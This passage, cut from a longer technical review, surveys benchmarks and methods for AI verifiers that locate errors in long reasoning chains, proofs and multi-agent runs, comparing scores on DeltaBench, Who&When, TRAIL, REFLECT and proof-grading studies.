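Verifiers' ability to locate errors carries over only partly to these settings. They have scored poorly on long reasoning chains. In early tests on agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, verifiers were hardly better than random guessing at identifying the step that caused a failure. Later methods have improved on those scores, but each benchmark sets a different task and counts success differently.

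### Long traces and outside facts

A reasoning model's trace can run to thousands of tokens and often includes ideas that the model abandons and claims that it later corrects. People also find such traces hard to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or backtracked.

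Outside mathematics, a step may also depend on a fact that isn't in the text. Chen and colleagues give the example of a trace that calculates the years between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025 as 2025 − 1992, after giving 1992 as the launch year. The subtraction follows from that premise, so a purely logical check passes it, but Hubble was launched in 1990. To catch the error, a verifier has to know the launch date or look it up.

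Their own tool sends factual claims to a web search and logical steps to a formal solver. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, the tool flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. This catches more errors, but it must also flag some obscure claims that are true.

### Science questions

The first benchmarks of this kind stayed close to school mathematics. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) asks a model whether a solution is correct, where the first error is, and why that step is wrong. It combines the three results as follows:

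- MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × (accuracy on the step) + w₃ × (accuracy on the step and the reason)

The w's are weights, and MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the correct/incorrect verdicts match the labels (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). A model that accepts every solution scores zero on all three terms. In 2024, Zeng, Liu and colleagues applied the same approach to subjects beyond mathematics in MR-Ben, which researchers still use as a test set.

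*LSR-Ben* covers logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. On it, prompted models mostly beat a PRM trained on mathematics. The benchmark separates factual errors from knowledge errors. In its example of a factual error, the problem places John in New York and a later step puts him in London. A verifier can catch this by rereading the problem, but it needs outside knowledge to catch a knowledge error such as a misremembered scientific law.

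### DeltaBench and long reasoning chains

The main evidence on long chains is DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* Three early reasoning models wrote its 1,236 chains, of which 562 are in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 in general reasoning. The average chain has 4,418 tokens, about six times as many as a ProcessBench solution.

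Labelling every line of such a chain would take too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections, each covering one sub-task, with an average of 16 sections per chain. Human annotators with graduate degrees then labelled each section. The verifier has to list all the faulty sections. Its score is the ordinary F1 of precision and recall (the share of faulty sections it flags), not the balanced F1 used in ProcessBench.

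The table gives averages over chains. The last four columns are F1.

| Verifier | Kind | Recall | Precision | F1 | Maths | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Prompted | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
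| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 |

Every prompted model in the table scores lowest on mathematics, so the inclusion of other subjects does not explain why DeltaBench is hard. The two PRMs, which were built for mathematics, score lowest on code. The code chains contain reasoning about programming problems, not finished programs like those OpenAI's CriticGPT was trained to review. However, the share of faulty sections may differ between subjects, and that alone would shift F1.

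Surprisingly, o1-mini led the 2024 ProcessBench comparison but comes last here. He et al. found that some reasoning models didn't follow the critique instructions, while others assumed the chain was correct without checking it properly. The smaller R1-Distill models tended to answer the original question instead. A better prompt or a newer model might well fix these failures to do the task. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to current ones.

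Prompted critics did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The PRMs, which score the sections in sequence, varied less with length but did worse overall. Longer chains probably also come from harder problems, so length may not be the only cause.

The gap between prompted models and PRMs depends on the cut-off used for PRM scores. In the main results, a PRM flags any section that scores more than one standard deviation below the average. With a cut-off at the lowest 5% of scores, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rises from 29.2 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo. He et al. regard that figure as inflated. Flagging 5% of the sections also means flagging fewer than one per chain, which is hard to reconcile with the reported recall of 74% and precision of 40%.

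Measuring how often the lowest-scored section is faulty requires no cut-off. That section is faulty in 49% of chains for the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 41% for the 72-billion-parameter one, so a person who reads only that section would find an error about half the time with the smaller PRM.

### Errors that the trace later corrects

DeltaBench has no stated rule for labeling an error that a later section repairs. Annotators marked whether each section was correct, whether it contained reflection (the model reconsidering its earlier work), and whether that reflection was right. Since every section has its own label, a repaired error presumably still counts as an error.

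This choice affects many chains because reasoning models constantly reconsider their work. About 68% of the reflections in DeltaBench were useless, and the rest helped. A verifier such as GPRM, which reads ahead to avoid penalising abandoned ideas, could lose points here for working as intended. A repaired slip is harmless if someone only wants to know whether to trust the final answer, but it may do harm if they use the steps as training data.

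### Who&When: which agent and which step

The error a verifier should find is harder to define in agent runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The verifier has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where that agent made the decisive error.

A step in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the correct answer is the earliest one. It is the origin of the failure and may come well before the first visible symptom.

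Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgments. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the sites to check whether the information was there, which a verifier with only the log can't do.

The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy (%) without access to the correct answer to the task. The short runs have at most 10 steps and come from automatically designed teams of agents. The long runs have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

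| Method | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On short runs, none of the three methods located the faulty step as often as random guessing would. When GPT-4o also had the right answer to the task, step-by-step judging beat chance, locating the step in 25.5% of runs. On long runs, it beat chance without the answer, with 8.8% accuracy, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 58 runs, so that is about five runs. On the longest runs, all three methods fell to nearly zero.

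The often-quoted figures of 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps come from different methods. The 53.5% is the average when the model reads the whole log at once, and the 14.2% is the average when it goes one step at a time. Reading the whole log at once averages only 8.7% on steps.

Naming the agent responsible for an error is also easier than finding the step where it occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a verifier can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

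Later methods do better by giving the verifier less to read. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters the log for likely errors and keeps the context needed to tell an initial error from its consequences. Adding this filter to an existing attribution method brings accuracy to 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 50.0% for identifying the faulty step, apparently on the same benchmark. Step accuracy is much higher than the earlier 14.2%, but half of the answers are still wrong.

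Errors remain hard to locate in longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that tracks each error through a run to find the critical one. On SWE-Bench Pro software tasks, where runs average about 120 steps, the method identifies the critical step in 24.4% of cases, about seven percentage points more than direct prompting. On τ²-Bench, it does so in 52.8% of cases.

Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failed run has one decisive step, and offers a benchmark that records several views of the same failure. The objection is reasonable, since the annotators of Who&When often found that more than one agent had made mistakes and had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

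### TRAIL: every error in an agent's log

In TRAIL, which Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built at Patronus AI, a model must find all the errors in a run instead of one. The dataset contains 148 logs of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. A log consists of spans, each recording one activity, such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators found 841 errors, and 575 of the 1,987 spans contain at least one.

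TRAIL defines reasoning errors more broadly than the mathematics benchmarks do. It includes formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, which together make up about 42% of its 841 errors. In one formatting error, an agent printed the first 20 characters of a text instead of the file structure of a code repository. TRAIL's logs are also long. They average about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and about 617,000 for SWE-bench with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, so three of the eight models tested couldn't process the SWE-bench set at all.

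The verifier gets one score for naming the right span and a stricter one, called joint accuracy, for naming both the span and the type of error. The last three rows below come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at the company Deepchecks, who tested newer models.

| Judge | GAIA, span | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, span | SWE-bench, joint |
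|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole log | 33.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 29.2 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3 | 61.6 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

GPT-5.4's span score on SWE-bench rises from 7.0 when it judges the whole log at once to 86.0 when it judges one span at a time, with additional checks on the run as a whole. The score of 7.0 is low even though it leaves out the 23% of SWE-bench logs that were too long for the model. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability.

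The size of the jump is partly misleading, however, because researchers have defined the span score in two ways. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of annotated error spans that the judge finds. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of the judge's flagged spans that are annotated as errors. A judge that flags every span would score 100% by the first definition and about 29% by the second. The 86.0 uses the second definition, so it means that few flags were wrong but doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's older score may not be comparable with it.

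A score of 7.0 is also far below what random flagging would probably earn by the second definition. To name a span, a judge has to copy a 16-character code from a log of several hundred thousand tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the types of error in the SWE-bench logs fairly well for this benchmark (an F1 of 41.0) but never named a correct span. Perhaps it detected many of the errors but copied the codes incorrectly, a problem that a judge given one span at a time doesn't have.

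*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reduces TRAIL to one target step per log and compares judges with simple guesses based on position. Always guessing the middle step was right 10% of the time on GAIA and 3% on SWE-bench. GPT-4o, given each step's name, status and attributes, never named the exact target step, though it came within two steps of it in 18% of the logs.

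### Planted errors in research runs

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write a long report. There is no single correct way to do this, so natural errors are hard to label. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) instead has a language model insert one error into a run or a report. Two people then check that the error is there and that the original is free of it. The REFLECT benchmark has 472 pairs, each made up of an original and its altered version.

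The judge scores the original and the altered version separately and succeeds if the original gets the higher score. It doesn't have to name a step. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that always gives both versions the same score gets 0%, and the chance level is not 50%. The table lists the kinds of planted error under the benchmark's own labels, with item counts calculated from the published percentages.

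| Where the error is | Kind | Items | Best judge (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Analysis | 40 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning | Structure | 29 | 48.3 | 41.4 |
| Reasoning | Faithfulness | 71 | 38.0 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | Structure | 11 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Tool use | Faithfulness | 67 | 59.7 | 55.2 |
| Tool use | Groundedness | 54 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Report | Relevance | 58 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
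| Report | Faithfulness | 83 | 51.8 | 33.7 |
| Report | Expression | 30 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Report | Synthesis | 29 | 65.5 | 48.3 |

Judges do well only on structural errors in tool use, of which there are just 11. They most often miss unfaithful reasoning, where the best of the 14 judges succeeds in only 38% of cases. Judges are generally weak at checking claims against evidence.

No judge is best on every type of error. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds on 53.0% of the tool-use errors but only 19.3% of the reasoning errors, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeds on 27.3% of the tool-use errors and 45.7% of the reasoning errors. Using both might catch errors that either would miss. Judging single steps or passages also worked better than scoring whole runs, as it did on TRAIL.

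A natural error often affects later steps, and those effects can reveal it. The planted errors have no such effects, because the editing model changes one step and leaves the rest of the run as it was.

### Decision models as cheap step scorers

Checking a long run with a large model is expensive, especially during training, when every step of every attempt needs a score. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, instead try a decision model, a general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions with a probability and writes no text. They ask the model, Jev 1.13, whether each step made progress towards completing the task.

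They compared its cost with Claude Sonnet 5's on samples from ProcessBench, MR-Ben, BIG-Bench Mistake and Who&When. The ranges cover all four benchmarks.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 items | $10.7 to $27.2 | $0.06 to $0.73 |
| Median time per item | 7.3 to 10.3 seconds | 0.25 to 0.32 seconds |
| Accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |

The missing accuracy figures are a serious gap because the comparison shows that the decision model is cheap and fast, but not that it can find errors.

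The evidence that the decision model's step scores are useful comes from training. Fan and colleagues trained a small agent to do household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. With a standard method that rewards every step of a run equally, the agent succeeded in 66.3% of tasks. Adding the step scores to the reward raised success to 90.0% overall, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms the agent had not seen before. In a separate test on a mixture of expert and random actions, the model gave an average score of 0.92 to picking up an object the task needs and 0.07 to picking up other objects.

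These scores measure progress rather than correctness, so a true but useless step should score low. The decision model's input also includes whether the run succeeded, which a verifier's usually doesn't. On a simulated shopping site, an untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so purchases scored far below searches. In a pilot run, the agent then learned to buy less, with purchases falling from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores could have treated buying itself as an error.

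### Comparing the domains

The scores can't be ranked by domain because the tasks and metrics differ too much. The last column below shows how much the scales vary.

| Benchmark | What the verifier must do | Metric | What a strategy without judgment scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Name the first wrong step, or none | Balanced F1 | 0 for accepting everything |
| DeltaBench | List every faulty section | F1 on faulty sections | 100 on recall for flagging everything |
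| Who&When | Name the decisive step in a failed run | Exact accuracy | 19.1 (short runs) or 4.2 (long runs) for guessing |
| TRAIL | List every faulty span | Share of errors found, or share of flags that are right | 100 or about 29 for flagging everything |
| REFLECT | Score the sound version higher | Share of pairs | 0 for giving equal marks |

The labelled data has too few long runs without errors, and this is its largest gap. Every run in Who&When failed, only four of the 148 logs in TRAIL are free of errors, and the chains in DeltaBench were selected as likely to contain mistakes. A verifier could therefore do well on all three and still reject most error-free runs, which would make it useless for routine monitoring.

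Good labels are also scarce for code. Running a program against tests can show that it fails, but not which earlier decision caused the failure, so people still have to read the trace. TRAIL has only 31 software logs, all from a single agent that was given extra restrictions to provoke errors.

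## Why do general models miss errors, and what reduces the misses?

General models often miss an error because they repeat the solution's argument instead of testing it, or because they fill in a missing step without detecting that it is missing. They also detect some errors too late and flag a later step that only inherited the mistake. Varying the prompts and checking short passages more closely have reduced the misses. Repeating the same check helps much less than it would if the misses were independent, because a model tends to miss the same errors every time.

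### Repeating the argument or repairing it

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines flawed olympiad proofs that language models had accepted. It describes two kinds of failure, both of which occurred in every model examined.

In one kind of miss, the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. In one reported example, gpt-oss-120b accepts a proof that combines inequalities in an invalid way, without looking further. Suppose a simpler proof goes from a > b and c > d to a − c > b − d. The step looks like ordinary algebra, and a verifier that only restates it will find nothing wrong. But with a = 3, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 1, the result is −2 > 1, which is false. To catch the error, the verifier has to try numbers or work out the result for itself.

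In the other kind, the verifier supplies the justification that the proof lacks. In their example, the proof's case analysis is incomplete, and gpt-oss-120b invents an argument to cover the gap, then marks the proof correct. Filling gaps is usually appropriate when reading a textbook, but a grader should judge the proof as written, not whether its conclusion can be proved. This behavior would help explain why verifiers did so badly on missing conditions in PRMBench and missing cases in Hard2Verify.

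Both failures seem more likely when one model writes the proof and checks it. *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, at first used one model for both tasks, in separate calls so that the checker couldn't see the writer's earlier reasoning. The checker still often missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to the writer and checker sharing the same reasoning tendencies.

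### Model size and the choice of prompt

Naik and colleagues then measured how often these misses occur. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The proofs came from three human-graded sets of olympiad-level solutions. Each model judged whole proofs without a reference solution. On the two sets marked out of 7, only a proof with full marks counted as correct.

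Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The small models trailed the frontier models by about 10 points at most, almost entirely because they missed more errors. Their missed-error rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

Small models were also up to 25% less consistent than frontier ones. Naik and colleagues measured this by running every check three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. A model that changes its verdict on a proof between runs must have been right at least once, so its wrong verdicts on that proof don't reflect a complete lack of ability.

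Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the model. Naik and colleagues used three existing prompts: an open-ended one, one based on a marking scheme, and a strict one for checking the proof step by step. With the strict prompt, most models missed almost no errors but rejected many valid proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at its high setting fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier reading step by step may overlook how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. Since the best and worst models were only 11 points apart on average, a ranking based on one prompt could easily be misleading.

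### A panel of specialised prompts

The inconsistent verdicts suggested that small models could find more errors with better prompts. To look for such prompts, Naik and colleagues took 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed, from IMO-GradingBench. The dataset includes grades but doesn't record where the errors are, so the researchers had GPT-5 Mini explain the error in each flawed proof, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. They inspected 15 of the 140 explanations themselves.

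Claude Code, a coding agent, then revised a set of prompts over and over. Its goal was that for every flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead gpt-oss-120b to the annotated error. It ended with 12 prompts that together missed only 3 of the 140 errors. (Elsewhere the paper says 5.)

Each prompt targets a particular way of missing errors. One has the model look for a counterexample to every stated lemma, and another has it check every "therefore". A third has the model repair the proof and reject the original if the repair is substantial. A model that tends to fix proofs silently will then report the repair, which reveals the gap.

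No single prompt led the model to find all 140 errors. With the strictest one, which tells the model to assume that the proof is wrong, it found only 108.

The near-perfect result for the full set of 12 is a generous measure of what gpt-oss-120b can do. The model had twelve attempts at each proof, and Claude Code had tuned the prompts on those same proofs. A model had also written the annotations, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether its own reviews matched them. If both models misread a proof in the same way, the misreading would count as a success. When Naik and colleagues tried the prompts on Qwen3.5-35B without further tuning, it flagged 90 of the 140 errors, and about 85% of those matched the annotation, so it found the annotated error in only about 76 proofs.

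The 12 prompts were also too strict for grading, and individual prompts had false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%. A second search, for balanced accuracy, produced the final panel. It makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. It does not use the repair prompt. The panel accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls judge it correct.

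With that threshold, rejecting a proof takes five objections, so a single mistaken one can't cause a valid proof to be rejected. Even if all five calls with the general prompt accept a proof, at least three of the seven specialised calls must also accept it.

The panel improved every open model. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The paper gives its largest gain in balanced accuracy as 9.1 points, although these figures differ by 9.7. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the panel missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the valid ones, the lowest false-alarm rate of any verifier in that comparison. The IMO-GradingBench figures include the proofs from the search, so the ProofBench gain is probably the better guide.

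The panel's gain doesn't come only from making more calls. Running the best ordinary prompt 12 times did worse than the panel, even when the voting threshold was chosen after seeing the results. One long prompt containing all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models aren't essential for checking proofs. That is fair for balanced accuracy, but GPT-5.2 at its high setting missed only 5% of the flawed proofs, about a third as many as gpt-oss-120b did with the panel. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missed errors would still choose the larger model, and making twelve calls cancels some of the small model's savings.

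### Errors that show up after they enter

A verifier can also detect an error and still blame the wrong step. Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h, and a solution works out the times like this:

- Step 1. The average speed is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h.
- Step 2. The round trip is 120 km.
- Step 3. The round trip takes 120 / 45 hours, or 2 hours 40 minutes.
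- Step 4. The outward leg takes 2 hours, so the return leg takes 40 minutes.

Step 1 averages the two speeds, which looks reasonable but is wrong because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. The true average is 40 km/h. Steps 2 and 3 contain no new mistake. The error becomes obvious only in step 4, since covering 60 km in 40 minutes requires 90 km/h, not the 60 km/h given in the problem. A verifier that reads forward and reports the first step that looks wrong may well choose step 4.

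Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for such cases, called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO). It needs no training and prompts a general model several times:

1. The forward check asks whether a step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far.
2. The backward check asks whether the same step is a sound basis for the next one.
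3. If a step passes the forward check but fails the backward check, the model splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again.
4. The earliest failure that remains becomes the starting point for a search. The model lists up to five steps that might be the source, rewrites each one and checks whether the new version fits the steps around it.
5. The model ranks the candidates using these results and names one.

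In the car example, step 3 passes the forward check because it follows from steps 1 and 2. It should fail the backward check, because a total of 2 hours 40 minutes leads to a return leg that contradicts the problem. This moves the suspected error from step 4 to step 3, but the actual error is in step 1, so the model still has to find it by rewriting steps. If the model changes step 4 to say that the return leg takes an hour, the new step contradicts the total in step 3. If it changes the average in step 1 to 40 km/h, the new step fits the problem, and the total becomes 3 hours, which leaves an hour for the return.

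The main comparison is with GoV, which also checks a solution piece by piece but only forwards. The table gives results for the first-error task on the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and on 450 medical reasoning traces, half of which contain a planted error.

| Traces | Model | GoV: TPR | GoV: TNR | PRO: TPR | PRO: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-32B | 94.8 | 68.1 | 94.3 | 68.1 |
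| Grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-72B | 97.4 | 71.0 | 90.7 | 76.8 |
| Grade-school maths | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.3 | 79.7 | 95.3 | 80.7 |
| Grade-school maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 93.3 | 68.6 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 27.6 | 71.1 | 40.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-72B | 80.4 | 28.9 | 72.4 | 38.2 |
| Medicine | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.1 | 33.8 | 48.9 | 42.2 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.3-70B | 88.4 | 12.4 | 86.7 | 27.1 |

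On the mathematics, the backward check changes balanced F1 very little, by −0.2 to +1.1 points. On the medical traces, balanced F1 rises by 2 to 19 points because PRO locates more of the errors, but PRO also rejects more of the sound traces with every model. Balanced accuracy hardly changes for three of the four models. With Qwen2.5-32B, it is 55.6 for PRO and 58.2 for a single reading of the whole trace, against a baseline of 50.

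The clearest support for the idea comes from an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable length. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 98.4 and GoV 99.4 on the shortest version, but PRO led 56.5 to 46.6 on the longest. We would expect this pattern if looking back helps most when an error has had time to spread to later steps.

The backward check doesn't seem to work well without the final ranking. Wang, Yang and colleagues removed parts of PRO in turn, using Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school solutions. The full method located 68.1% of the errors. Without the ranking, it located only 44.9%, less than the 56.3% it located without the ranking, the backward check and the splitting. Presumably a failed backward check only narrows the error down to a group of nearby steps, and something else must still pick the right one. GoV also located 68.1% without any of these parts, so for this model PRO's additions mostly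 make up for a weaker starting point.

Their medical example also shows how hard it can be to identify where an error originates. A trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes commits to an unsupported cause in step 2. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is nonsense, since furosemide is a diuretic drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV reported step 5 and PRO reported step 2, the labelled answer. The error in step 5 doesn't obviously follow from step 2, and either report would probably have helped a reader who wanted to know what was wrong with the trace.

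### Solutions written one thought at a time

Verifiers sometimes blame the wrong step because the solution is one continuous block of text and they have to decide where each step starts. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to stop after each thought before writing the next. When an answer was wrong, the same model read its numbered thoughts, identified the first wrong one, and tried again from that point, much as PaLM 2 did in the 2023 backtracking experiment.

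The study tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. It mainly measured how often the text before the flagged point was free of errors. This was true in 60% to 80% of cases when the reasoning was presented as separate thoughts, and in 30% to 45% when it was presented as ordinary text and the model had to quote the faulty passage.

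This measure also rewards flags that come too early, and a model that always flagged its first thought would score 100%. The larger models' flags clustered around the reference location, though, so early flagging isn't the main explanation. The reference is less reliable. It came from three other language models, which all agreed on only 51% of the structured solutions. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest location. The three agreed on 58% of the ordinary-text solutions, but only with a tolerance of a tenth of the solution's length. Some of the gap between the two formats may therefore be noise in the reference.

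Even so, locating the mistake correctly helped. New attempts that started from error-free steps reached the right answer two to four times as often as attempts that still contained the mistake. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the whole procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40%.

Structure helps a model find an error it knows is there, but the gain disappeared when the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer needed correcting. With one check per round, the procedure spoiled 10.9% of the correct answers and fixed 6.2% of the incorrect ones. Samanta and colleagues got a net gain only after adding a safeguard that restored the original answer whenever the process ended without the model accepting a new one.

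### Checking steps with a logic solver

A program that applies fixed rules rejects an invalid inference however persuasively it is worded, which makes it an attractive check on a language model. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver this way while the model is still writing. For each step, the model states its premises, any background knowledge it relies on, and its conclusion. A model then translates all three into a formal language.

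Take the premise "Alex is a father", the background fact "a father is a parent" and the conclusion "Alex is a parent". The solver assumes the first two and adds the opposite of the conclusion, that Alex is not a parent. These can't all be true, so the conclusion follows. The step then gets a score:

- Step score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or can't parse the translation, and a value in between if the solver can't decide. Fidelity is 1 if the assumptions are consistent, come from the problem and add only acceptable background knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much each counts toward the step's score. If that score, or the average so far, is too low, the model discards the step and writes another using the solver's feedback.

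Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions, and it did better than ordinary step-by-step answers in 133 of 168 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. Its accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, rose from 54.3% to 79.9%, but its accuracy on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, fell from 61.9% to 54.6%. With Gemini 2.5 on questions about tax law, the share of steps that failed the solver's checks rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

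The share of steps that pass makes the method look good because the method discards steps until the solver accepts one. A rising share shows that the search works as designed, but not how many real errors the solver caught. Measuring that would require comparing the solver's verdicts with human labels, as verifier benchmarks do.

The solver also depends on what the model gives it. If the background knowledge includes "every parent is tired", the solver will confirm that Alex is tired. The fidelity score should catch this, but it relies on a language model to decide whether an assumption is acceptable. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every verification failure it catalogued to bad input of this sort rather than to the judging itself. One verifier in that study passed all 42 of its unit tests, then received the wrong subproblems from the model whose work it was checking. Formal proof checkers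 such as Lean have the same weakness, which FaithSieve's test of each translation only partly removes.

### Eight passes that must all agree

The simplest remedy is to check a proof several times and accept it only if every pass accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this rule pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. It suits a verifier that accepts too many flawed proofs, because one pass that finds an error is enough to reject the proof. In their tests, the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added passes, whereas majority voting made almost no difference, as was also the case on Hard2Verify.

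The arithmetic looks excellent. On VerifierBench, the set of advanced proofs described earlier, Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepts 95.2% of the valid proofs and 61.3% of the flawed ones. If eight passes were independent of one another, the chance that all eight accept would be:

- Valid proof: 0.952⁸ ≈ 0.67
- Flawed proof: 0.613⁸ ≈ 0.02

The verifier would miss 2% of the flawed proofs instead of 61%, but reject about 33% of the valid ones instead of 5%. Its balanced F1 would rise from 55 to about 80, above every single-pass score on that benchmark, including GPT-5.5-xhigh's.

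Real passes are far from independent. Kong and colleagues applied the eight-pass rule to the verifier they had trained from this model. The share of flawed proofs accepted fell from 23% to 15%, and the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Independent passes would have cut these shares to nearly zero and 19%, respectively. These rates imply that the eight passes had about the same effect as 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones. The test set had only 94 proofs, but sampling error could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

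Samanta and colleagues report a second set of figures, averaged over models and test sets, from models that checked their own answers nine times.

| Rule | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Accept only if all nine checks accept | 30.9 | 94.6 |
| Majority of nine | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Reject only if all nine checks reject | 94.6 | 34.7 |

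If the checks were independent, the setup in the second row would have accepted only about 3% of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones. It accepted 30.9% of the right answers and 5.4% of the wrong ones, roughly the rates expected from two and a half to three independent checks. Part of the difference comes from averaging over models with different error rates, which makes the checks look less independent than they are.

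In both sets of figures, the stricter rule catches more errors but also rejects more sound work, as Barkallah and colleagues point out for repeated runs of their method. Correlation between the passes reduces both effects, which is why Kong and colleagues rejected so few valid proofs.

### Blind spots that every pass shares

An average acceptance rate of 61.3% can hide two very different kinds of proof. Suppose that half of the flawed proofs contain an error the model never sees, and that it accepts each of the others 22.6% of the time. A single pass then accepts 61.3% of all the flawed proofs, as before. Eight passes catch nearly all of the second group and none of the first, so the verifier still accepts 50% of the flawed proofs, not 2%. Further passes wouldn't help at all. (The split is invented.)

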